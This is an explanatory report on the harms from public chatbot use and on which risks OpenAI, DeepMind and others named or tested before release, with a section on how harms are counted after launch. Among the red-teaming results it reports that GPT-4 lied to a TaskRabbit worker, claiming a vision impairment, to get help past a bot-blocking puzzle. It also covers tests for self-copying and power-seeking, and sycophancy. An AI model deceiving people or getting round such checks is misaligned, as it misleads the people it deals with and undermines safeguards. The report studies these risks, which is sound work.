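# Harms from public use of AI chatbots, and what developers expected

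## What counts as a harm, and when was it anticipated?

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational product, built on a large language model, that the public may use for any task. The American company OpenAI released the first mass-market one, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok followed. People use these products to draft letters, do coursework, ask about symptoms and talk over a divorce, and some of that use has done damage. False answers have misled people, private conversations have leaked, teachers can no longer be sure who wrote the homework, some users' mental health has suffered, and criminals have used chatbots for fraud. Developers, meaning the companies that train the models and offer the chatbots, had warned of some of this in print before it happened. To judge how well they did, we need to decide what counts as a harm and what a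 developer must have done to have anticipated it.

### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot is built on a mathematical function that takes a string of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next (a token is a word or a piece of one). Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The program picks a token, adds it to the string and runs the function again until the answer is complete.

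*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) outlines two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. At this point the model does little more than predict text, so a user who typed in a question might get back a list of similar questions. In post-training, the developer trains the model to give good responses. One method is to show it queries paired with ideal answers. Another uses human ratings. People compare the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their verdicts, then adjusts the chatbot's weights to favour answers that the second model scores highly. For questions with a known solution, such as a sum, a program can do the grading. Developers usually add safety training at this stage too, so that the model avoids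 certain kinds of response.

So the first stage favours likely text, even if it is false, and the rating step favours text that people liked, even if it is flattering.

Neither stage limits the model to one subject. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, point out that earlier chatbots were mostly built for one domain, such as customer service or health, whereas the same ChatGPT handles programming, translation, advice and emotional reflection. This range makes harms harder to anticipate. The maker of a bank's customer-service bot has a list of the tasks it should perform and can ask what might go wrong with each. OpenAI has no such list for ChatGPT, because users choose the purpose and may change it halfway through a conversation.

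The role people give a chatbot changes with their purpose. In the conversations that *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) covers, people who treated ChatGPT as an assistant mostly wanted things such as emails and translations. When they treated it as a companion, 43.3% of the conversations were roleplay and 24.3% concerned mental health. When they treated it as an adviser, the most common topics were health (20.8%) and money (15.7%).

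### Who uses chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT had a million registered users within five days of its release. Chatterji and colleagues counted more than 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. CTV News put the figure at 900 million for late February 2026. At the end of September, OpenAI announced more than 1.2 billion, according to the Serbian news report *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026). Google's Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two totals are not directly comparable, because Gemini's includes people who open the app only once a month. ChatGPT's total also somewhat overstates the number of people, because one person can have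 two accounts.

With this many users, even rare mishaps can affect many people. A mishap that happens to one user in a million each week would affect 1,200 ChatGPT users a week, but a week-long trial with a thousand testers would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting it.

Most of these people pay nothing. DoNews, citing Bloomberg, reports in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* that OpenAI had somewhat more than 100 million paying users in December 2026, or roughly one in twelve of its weekly users. Free users do not always get a company's best model. Rijo notes that free Gemini accounts have had only Flash-Lite since 9 October, while Google has kept the stronger Flash and Pro models for subscribers. A safety result for a company's best model may therefore be weak evidence about the model most of the public uses.

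The largest study of what people talk about with chatbots is still by Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, took one message from each, and had software sort the messages so that no researcher read them. By June 2025, 73% of messages had nothing to do with paid work, up from 53% a year before. Practical guidance made up about 29% of use, while writing and looking for information made up about 24% each. Requests for tutoring or teaching were 10.2% of all messages, computer programming was 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection were only 1.9%.

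OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the most common uses, in the same order as before, and that making and analysing images and other media has grown to 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. Over half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, so a safety test only in English misses how most of them use the product.

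The 1.9% figure for personal matters may make this use seem rarer than it is. ChatGPT was handling about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is roughly 50 million a day. The share of messages is also a poor guide to the share of people who use chatbots this way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) includes a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% of whom had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. Both figures can be right, because someone who confides in ChatGPT twice a year and asks it for recipes every day adds almost nothing to the 1.9%.

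Chatterji and colleagues' sample also excludes users who gave their age as under 18, anyone not logged in, anyone who had opted out of sharing data for training, and any conversations that users had deleted. These are sensible privacy rules, but they remove children and probably many of the conversations that people found most embarrassing. According to surveys summarised in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), about two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, and around three in ten do so daily.

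Outside researchers have tried to avoid the company's filters by collecting chat histories directly from users. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use accounted for 55–64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. Over three years, conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or setting a task, rose from a few per cent to around a fifth or more. The participants did paid online piecework and agreed to sell their chat logs, so the percentages do not represent whole countries. The rise is better supported, because it also appears within individual users' histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also criticise OpenAI's "practical guidance" category for combining questions about symptoms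 with questions about religious practice, which anyone studying medical harm would want to separate.

### Risk, harm and incident

A harm is damage that has occurred to a person, a group, an institution or society, and a risk is a harm that might occur, considered with its likelihood and severity. These definitions are fairly standard. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) takes similar ones from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

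An incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Incidents and harms overlap only partly. In one case that Li and colleagues examined, a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down. Readers of the report can't tell whether the dog would have recovered, so the researchers assumed the worst and recorded a severe harm. Other harms build up without any single event to report. For example, a student who relies on a chatbot for three years may never learn to build an argument. Li and colleagues expect incident databases to miss slow harms like this because the databases define an incident as a single event.

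It also matters who is harmed. Besides users, chatbot use can harm third parties who don't use the chatbot themselves, such as the target of a scam letter. It can also harm institutions, as when several magazines closed their online submission pages after a flood of poor machine-written stories. One event can harm all three groups. When a lawyer files a precedent that a chatbot invented, the lawyer's reputation suffers, the client may lose the case, and the court loses time. Li and colleagues attribute such cases both to the model's invention and to the lawyer's failure to check it.

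In most of the 499 incidents studied, the damage fell on people or groups who had not used the system. That finding is not specific to chatbots. It covers generative AI of every kind, including faked video and cloned voices, and fewer than half of the incidents involved a system that produced only text. It does point to harms that developers can miss, because people who have not used a product cannot complain from inside it as users can. The target of a scam letter, for example, may not even know that a chatbot wrote it.

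### Degrees of anticipation

The claim that a developer "knew this could happen" can mean very little or a great deal, depending on how far it had gone towards dealing with the risk before release.

| Degree | What the developer has done | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Described the risk in a published document before anyone reported the harm | Whether anybody at the company acted on it |
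| Judged important | Put it ahead of other risks, in print or in staff and money | Whether this particular model has the problem |
| Tested | Measured it in the model before release | How bad a result would have to be to change anything |
| Made launch-blocking | Fixed in advance a result that stops the release | Whether the test resembles real use |

Naming a harm takes little effort. Rao and colleagues collected model cards, the short documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Most people who write these cards are developers of open models, not the companies behind the big chatbots. Of 64,116 cards with a section on risks, 96% had a section that exactly duplicated another card's, and about 53,000 kept the template's placeholder text asking the writer to fill in information.

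Importance is the hardest of the four degrees to judge from outside, because companies seldom publish how much they spent on each risk. The degrees also don't always occur in order. A team may test for a risk because a ready-made test exists, even if no one thought the risk was important.

A developer can name a risk without being ready for it. Suppose a developer called Larkfield publishes a forty-page report on risks before launching its chatbot, and page 31 warns that users may rely on the chatbot for advice about medicines. Its staff ask the model 500 questions about drug interactions, and pharmacists judge 480 of the answers correct. Nobody has decided beforehand what score would delay the launch, so Larkfield accepts 96% as good enough and releases the chatbot.

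A year later the public is sending it a million such questions a day. At the same error rate, it gives 40,000 wrong answers daily. One goes to a man who asks what would help his sore knee. Three weeks earlier, in the same conversation, he mentioned that he takes the blood thinner warfarin. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin, and he ends up in hospital. None of the 500 test questions depended on a fact given three weeks earlier. The hospital has no way to tell Larkfield, which learns of the case from a newspaper.

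Larkfield can truthfully say that it named this risk and tested for it. For conversations like this man's, it had only named it.

### The dating rule

A document counts as anticipating a harm only if it was published before anyone reported that harm, because dangers are easy to list once they have been in the news.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a developer's report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards, illustrates the rule. It came out in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Its writers had already been able to observe false answers and students cheating, so the card's statements about these harms are not evidence of foresight about ChatGPT's first months. Such evidence has to date from before ChatGPT's release. The card can still count as evidence of foresight about a harm that first came to light later, for example in 2024.

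The rule is rough and errs in both directions. A company hears its users' complaints before journalists do, so a document can look like foresight when its writers had already seen the harm in private. A perceptive internal memo, meanwhile, doesn't count if the company never released it. Warnings that a model "may produce harmful content" predate nearly every harm on record, but they are too vague to have helped anyone prepare for a particular one. A document therefore counts only if it describes the harm closely enough that a reader would have recognised it when it occurred.

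## What did developers expect before release?

OpenAI was publishing warnings about its language models almost four years before it released ChatGPT. Developers' warnings at first focused on people using models to deceive others, and only gradually came to include harm to the users themselves.

### GPT-2: fear of fake text

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a model called GPT-2, but withheld the full version and released one about a thirteenth of the size. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full model had 1.5 billion adjustable weights and had learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue almost any opening with coherent paragraphs, but not reliably. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

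OpenAI's post about GPT-2 listed four malicious uses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). In all four, the person using the model deceives or abuses others and is never the victim. The same post listed "more capable dialogue agents" as a benefit. Leaving out harm to users was less of an oversight than it may seem, because GPT-2 only continued text, and few people would have thought to ask it about a medical symptom.

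In May 2019 OpenAI released a somewhat larger version and shared the two largest with selected partners in AI and security research. It considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would build something similar, how people were already using the smaller model, and how much demand there was for good uses. It called the policy an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. So OpenAI had named these risks and judged them important enough to withhold a release, but it had not made them launch-blocking, because it never specified a result that would have stopped it from releasing the full model.

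OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as models grew more reliable and coherent. GPT-2 needed several tries to produce a good sample, so the lack of observed misuse over nine months was weak evidence about how people would use a model that could produce one on the first try.

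### GPT-3: a longer list of misuses

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI's discussion of its possible harms concentrated on misuse and bias, with a short passage on energy. The list of misuses now included misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, "fraudulent academic essay writing" and pretexting (inventing a story to win a victim's trust). OpenAI reasoned that a shortage of people who can write well limits many of these activities, and that a good enough model would remove the shortage.

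The phrase about essays appeared more than two years before ChatGPT, so it counts under the dating rule. It is only four words long, but any teacher would have recognised what it described. OpenAI's follow-up work would not have detected students cheating on essays, because its staff monitored forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud. They found a good deal of discussion of misuse after GPT-2's release, fewer experiments later on, and no successful deployments. Threat analysts whom OpenAI consulted about state-backed groups had seen no change in those groups' operations either. OpenAI concluded that the threat was not immediate but that much more reliable models could change this.

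OpenAI also overlooked students in one of its arguments for calm. It argued that if a propaganda bot writes sensible posts 99% of the time and gibberish 1% of the time, someone still has to read everything to catch the gibberish, so the operation can't grow very large. That is a fair point about propaganda, but it doesn't apply to a student, who needs only one essay and can read it before handing it in.

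OpenAI tested whether people could tell news articles of about 500 words written by GPT-3 from articles written by humans. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. With a deliberately poor model as a control, they were right 88% of the time. The test measured GPT-3's ability to write news articles that pass as human, which makes fake news possible, but not whether anyone would use it for that. OpenAI also tested for bias by checking which words GPT-3 associated with different groups of people. For 83% of 388 occupations, GPT-3 was more likely to continue a phrase such as "The detective was a" with a male word than a female one.

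The main discussion did not cover users who ask GPT-3 a question and believe a wrong answer. OpenAI noted that the model contradicted itself and lost coherence over long passages, but listed these as technical limitations. Its main concern remained deliberate abuse. In 2022, it reported that the misuse it had caught included spam for dubious medical products.

### DeepMind's 21 risks

The fullest forecast from before ChatGPT came from DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks in six areas. They worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, drawing on research in several disciplines, news reports and their own experience. They marked 11 of the risks "observed", meaning the problem was already well documented, and 10 "anticipated", meaning more work was needed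 to establish how likely the risk was and in what circumstances.

| Area | Marked "observed" | Marked "anticipated" |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; norms that exclude people; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring sensitive information |
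| Misinformation | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, as in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
| Malicious uses | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and scams; code for cyberattacks or weapons; surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction | Stereotypes from giving a chatbot an implied gender or ethnicity | Overreliance or unsafe use when people treat a chatbot as human-like; exploiting users' trust |
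| Automation, access and environment | Environmental costs; unequal access to benefits | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work |

The marks don't reliably show which harms had already happened. The risk of leading users to unethical acts was marked "observed" on the evidence that GPT-3 did little better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of behaviour, not that any user had been led to act unethically. Disinformation was marked only "anticipated", although a college student had already used GPT-3 to write a fake blog post that reached the top of the technology site Hacker News. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version published the next year, moved disinformation to "observed" and unequal access to "anticipated". Its evidence on disinformation again included the student's blog post, so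 the researchers seem to have changed what they counted as "observed" more than they learned of new harm.

The 2021 analysis of false answers by Weidinger and colleagues holds up well. A model's training text contains false statements from novels, jokes and honest mistakes. Even a model trained only on true sentences would make errors. After training on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", it might assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". Whether a sentence is true can also depend on when and where someone says it, which the training text often doesn't record. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not fully solve the problem.

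They also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time. People soon learn to ignore the less accurate model, but they come to depend on the more accurate one and stop checking it, so its rare mistakes do more damage. If this is correct, halving a chatbot's error rate could still increase the harm from its errors.

The researchers mentioned cheating in one sentence, in a passage on fraud and impersonation. They noted that people might present a model's text as their own, for example in an exam, but did not discuss how this would affect schools.

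Advice to vulnerable users came up in three separate places:

- Under sensitive information, they considered a person who asks for a method of suicide. A model that simply answered truthfully would miss the chance to suggest a helpline, and might contribute to self-harm. They filed this beside the leaking of military and business secrets and marked the whole category "anticipated".
- Under material harm from bad information, marked "observed", they cited a trial in which medical practitioners tested a chatbot built on GPT-3. When a fictitious patient asked whether to end their life, it replied "I think you should".
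- Under conversational agents, they imagined an anxious, sad user who wants a therapist or a friend, and a chatbot that falsely claims to be a qualified therapist. This was "anticipated".

That is close enough to pass the dating rule for dangerous advice on self-harm. In each example, though, the damage comes from one bad reply. The pages on conversational agents are mainly about people who overestimate a chatbot's competence or tell it too much. The researchers pointed out that this can happen even when people know a chatbot isn't human, because they still respond socially to human-like behaviour. People may also confide more in a machine because it won't judge them, and a company could use what they reveal for surveillance or to make its product more addictive. The researchers raised the possibility of excessive use, by analogy with video recommendations, but did not describe someone whose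 condition worsens over months of conversation, or a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions. They said there was little research on how people interact with powerful chatbots.

The survey listed risks without ranking them and relied on other people's tests. It also raised the question of how accurate a model must be before anyone can safely release it. Developers need an answer before they can use a test to block a launch. Weidinger and colleagues returned to the question in 2022 without answering it, and added that someone would have to decide who sets the threshold.

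Other companies published warnings and tests before opening chatbots of their own. In 2021 researchers at Facebook, now Meta, and elsewhere described an "impostor" effect, in which a chatbot gives unsafe advice in a medical emergency or to someone who talks of self-harm. Meta opened its BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. In January 2022 Google reported testing whether answers from its LaMDA model were safe and factually supported. LaMDA was later used in the first version of Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini. In August 2022 Anthropic published almost 39,000 attempts by paid testers to make its models misbehave, about half a year before it released Claude.

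### What came with ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to gather users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. According to the announcement, the dialogue format allowed ChatGPT to admit its mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests. A notice in the product warned that ChatGPT might occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information. OpenAI did not publish a system card with the release.

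OpenAI described the release of ChatGPT as a way to learn, consistent with its policy of iterative deployment. Under that policy, it releases models in steps and uses the problems that turn up to guide later safeguards. This also meant that ChatGPT's first public users had less published information about its dangers than researchers had received about GPT-3.

OpenAI finished training ChatGPT's successor, GPT-4, in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. This testing had been under way for about three months when ChatGPT was released, but OpenAI didn't publish the results until March 2023. Its staff may well have foreseen some of ChatGPT's early harms without publishing a warning.

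### The GPT-4 system card

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* set out twelve areas of risk:

1. hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model presents as fact
2. harmful content
3. bias and unequal quality of service
4. disinformation and influence operations
5. conventional and unconventional weapons
6. privacy
7. cybersecurity
8. risky emergent behaviours, such as seeking power
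9. interactions with other systems
10. economic impacts
11. acceleration, meaning a race between developers that lowers safety standards
12. overreliance, meaning that users trust or depend on the model too much

In the technical report that contained the card, OpenAI (2023) introduced these as "some of the risks we foresee" and gave six examples: bias, disinformation, over-reliance, privacy, cybersecurity and proliferation. ChatGPT's users had already encountered some of the harms, so not all of them were predictions. To reduce hallucinations, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false.

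More than 50 outside experts took part in OpenAI's red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully before others do. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, economics, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose the fields based partly on risks seen in earlier models and partly on growing user interest. It then guessed which areas were most dangerous, tested those, and adjusted as it went. It acknowledged that the experts tended to have a university education or industry experience, and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also thought its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

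In the weapons tests, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research without loss of accuracy. However, its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. It could draft convincing phishing emails when given some background about the target.

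The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help, and found that it could not. In one of the smaller tasks, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The Center did not have access to the final version of GPT-4, which was better in some of the relevant ways, and OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need further experiments.

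OpenAI also hired forecasters to estimate how the launch would affect the race between developers. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would slow the race. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and launched without the further delay.

For more ordinary harms, OpenAI mostly measured GPT-4 against its predecessor:

- GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding claims absent from a text it had been told to stick to.
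- It complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often.
- It followed OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, 29% more often.
- On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out abusive language, 0.73% of its replies were toxic, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

These are real improvements, but we can't tell from an 82% drop in forbidden answers, relative to an earlier model, how often the new one still gives them. OpenAI did give an absolute figure for a test of common misconceptions, on which accuracy rose from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. The model still got about four in ten questions wrong, though the questions were chosen to be difficult. OpenAI didn't say what score on any of these tests would have stopped the launch. It had also designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English and from an American point of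 view.

OpenAI listed self-harm first among five kinds of harmful content. In the example it published, a user asked how to hide self-injury. An early version of GPT-4 complied, while the released version declined and suggested talking to a mental health professional or someone the user trusted. OpenAI was testing whether the model would refuse a dangerous request. Such a test would miss a user who never makes one but talks to the chatbot every night instead of to friends.

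The GPT-4 system card briefly mentions sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth, in a footnote to a sentence about bias. OpenAI described it there as repeating back a user's preferred answer and noted that it can get worse as models grow. Training on human ratings encourages sycophancy, but the card doesn't report any measurement of it in GPT-4.

Developers gave more thought to overreliance. OpenAI said that GPT-4's mistakes were harder to notice than those of earlier models because they came in an authoritative tone and among accurate details. It expected users to check less as their trust grew, and to have the most trouble spotting errors in subjects they didn't know. Like DeepMind's researchers, OpenAI thought that false answers could become more dangerous as models became more truthful. Some early studies suggested that the model's hedging might also increase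 overreliance, because users came to trust it for its caution.

In the same passage, OpenAI also wrote that as people grew comfortable with the model, depending on it might keep them from developing new skills or make them lose important ones they already had. The same worry applies to homework, but the card had no section on education, even though education experts were among the testers. OpenAI reported no measurements of either overreliance or lost skills. Much of its remedy was to advise companies that would build products on GPT-4 to document the model's limits, remind users to evaluate its answers critically, and avoid implying that it is human.

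The privacy section covered personal information in the training data and whether someone could use GPT-4 to identify a stranger by combining pieces of information. It did not cover what might happen to the information users typed into ChatGPT about themselves. DeepMind's researchers had at least foreseen that people would confide in chatbots.

### Emotional reliance on GPT-4o

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, included a section on attachment to the chatbot, which could hold a spoken conversation. During early testing, OpenAI had noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together". This remark seemed harmless to OpenAI, but it thought the effects over longer periods needed study. It warned that users might form social relationships with the AI and need less human contact, which could comfort lonely people but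 might also harm healthy relationships. It gave no figure for how often such attachment occurred. The public had already been using the text version for about three months, since its release in May.

### Which risks developers tested

The table shows which risks each developer only named and which it also tested in its own model. DeepMind's survey tested no model, so the table gives the 2021 mark instead. A test may cover only part of a risk, as OpenAI's experiment with news articles did. The risks tested in GPT-4 mostly show up in a single answer or a short task. OpenAI reported no results for overreliance, loss of skills or sycophancy, which do much of their damage over many conversations.

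| Risk | OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI on GPT-3, 2020 | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | OpenAI on GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | – | – | Observed | Tested |
| Bad medical or legal advice | – | – | Observed | Tested |
| Advice that encourages self-harm | – | – | Observed in one example, anticipated in another | Tested |
| Overreliance | – | – | Anticipated | Named |
| Loss of skills | – | – | – | Named |
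| Sycophancy | – | – | Only as agreement with a user's stereotypes | Named, in a footnote |
| Chatbot as therapist or friend | – | – | Anticipated | – |
| Cheating in education | – | Named | Anticipated, in one sentence | – |
| Exposure of personal data from training text | – | – | Observed | Tested |
| Misuse of what users confide | – | – | Anticipated | – |
| Disinformation | Named | Tested | Anticipated | Tested |
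| Fraud and phishing | Named | Named | Anticipated | Tested |
| Help with cyberattacks | – | – | Anticipated | Tested |
| Help with weapons | – | – | Anticipated | Tested |
| Biased or abusive language | Named | Tested | Observed | Tested |
| Lost or worse jobs | – | – | Anticipated | Named |
| Model copies itself or seeks power | – | – | – | Tested |

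## How are harms found, and how do the counts compare with developers' lists?

After a chatbot's release, a harm becomes known only if someone notices it and records it where others can find it. The company may see signs of it in its logs, the user may complain, a lawyer may file a suit, or a researcher may go looking. Different harms come to light in each of these ways, so two counts made in good faith can show different harms as the most common. Any comparison of developers' warnings with later harms has to account for how those harms were found.

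### What the company can see

A company that runs its own chatbot can see far more of how people use it than any outsider can. It can have software scan conversations for signs of fraud, abuse or distress, and staff can review what the software flags and close accounts. Some companies publish reports on the criminals and state-backed groups they catch this way.

However, companies can only monitor use on their own servers, so they can't see what people do with open models downloaded and run at home. In the study of 499 incidents introduced in the first section, Li and colleagues found that whenever reports of faked nude images named the tool, it was built on an open model such as the image generator Stable Diffusion.

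The totals companies publish are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares AI use with an index of incidents, warns that figures such as Anthropic's count of banned accounts reflect how much a company invests in detection. A company that doubles the number of people looking for fraud may ban twice as many accounts even if the amount of fraud hasn't changed. Such totals also mix harms that occurred with harms the company prevented.

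Researchers can use stored conversations to study ordinary use too, as Chatterji and colleagues did from inside OpenAI and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did with logs they bought from users. A log shows what the chatbot told someone, but not what the person did next. In the first section's example, the chatbot of an invented developer, Larkfield, suggested ibuprofen to a man on warfarin. Larkfield's log contains the bad advice and no further messages from the man. It would look the same if he had ignored the advice, or had taken one tablet and been fine.

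### Counting rare events

Nobody can read a billion people's conversations, so software has to sort them. When a harm is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases.

Suppose Larkfield has a million users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are in crisis this week. (OpenAI has published a figure of this size for weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning.) Larkfield's detector catches 90% of the people in crisis and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It therefore:

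- rightly flags 1,350 people and misses 150
- wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500
- flags 11,335 people in all, or 1.13% of users.

The flagged share is over seven times the true rate, so the number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of people in crisis. Only about 12% of the flagged people are in crisis. The detector is still useful, because someone it flags is about 80 times as likely to be in crisis as the average user, and it may be reasonable to show a helpline number to seven people who don't need it for every one who does.

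Larkfield can correct the count if it knows how often the detector errs. It subtracts the false-flag rate from the flagged share, then divides by the difference between the detector's two rates:

(1.1335% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.15%

The result depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If Larkfield believes this rate is 1% when it is really 1.1%, the formula gives 0.26% of users in crisis. If the real rate is 0.9%, the formula gives 0.04%. To measure the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, Larkfield's staff would have to check tens of thousands of ordinary conversations by hand. A new version of the detector could also raise or lower the published figure even if the users stayed the same.

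### Complaints, news stories and lawsuits

Users complain to the company only when they notice a problem and mind it. Someone who believes a false answer won't report it, and someone who enjoys flattery may rate it highly. Complaints can also be double-counted. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the notices OpenAI receives under the European Union's Digital Services Act may include several about the same incident.

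Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, looked for unprompted complaints on the discussion site Reddit. They searched 51 of its forums for posts about seven chatbots and model families, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, from ChatGPT's release to 1 June 2025. After removing duplicates and very short comments, they had 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. A language model picked out each problem and sorted it into one of seven categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It chose the right category for 87% of the 200 entries that the researchers had also sorted by hand.

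Most complaints were about validity and reliability, such as false or inconsistent answers, which made up 61.3% of reports on average across the seven. Threats to safety, which included bad advice and emotional dependence, made up 6.4% of all reports, unfairness 4.5% and privacy 3.9%. ChatGPT received more safety complaints than would be expected from its overall volume, Gemini more privacy complaints, and Claude more complaints in the category that covers instability and disruption.

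Some posts describe harms that would not make a news story. One user compared an update to watching a friend being slowly lobotomised. Another wanted to stop making an effort after seeing fellow students get the same grade without any.

These percentages show what people post about, which is different from what harms them most. Most of the forums were about AI, so their members probably use chatbots more than the average person. The researchers also collected top-ranking posts, which favours complaints that many readers share. Nobody checked whether the complaints were true, and some, such as those about service interruptions, describe annoyances rather than harms. The method is also poorly suited to finding fraud, because swindlers won't complain about a chatbot that helped them, and their victims have no particular reason to visit a forum about ChatGPT.

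Journalists can reach some of the people who don't use the complaint button. They can talk to a bereaved family or a school, and they can try the product themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 news report that Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. But reporters look for what is new, so they probably won't cover the five-hundredth lawyer to cite a precedent that a chatbot invented. A falling number of stories can therefore mean either that a harm has become rarer or that it has become too common to be news.

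A lawsuit can uncover company records that no reporter could get. But it requires a person with a lawyer and a loss they can hope to prove, which rules out most small or gradual harms. A count of lawsuits is a count of claimed harms, because plaintiffs file allegations and a settlement may end a case before any court decides whether the chatbot contributed.

Regulators can investigate a company without waiting for someone to sue. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings after parents had asked it to delete them, which the parents could hardly have discovered themselves. But few laws require companies to report harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules as of May 2026 in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving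 certain high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law applies to a handful of developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that requires reports specifically about AI.

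### Incident databases

Three public databases gather many of these scattered reports:

- The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from volunteers, mostly news articles, and human editors group them into incidents.
- The AIAAIC repository, whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also relies on human review.
- The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same event. Language models then decide whether the event was an incident, a hazard (something that could have led to one) or neither.

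By mid-2026 the AIID had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The counts differ partly because the two work differently. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the OECD's monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a death in March and a news story about the resulting lawsuit in August may become two incidents. It also picks up general articles about a danger. One weakness of the AIID is that its contents depend a good deal on what a small group of people happen to read. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, who mostly sent in articles they had come across.

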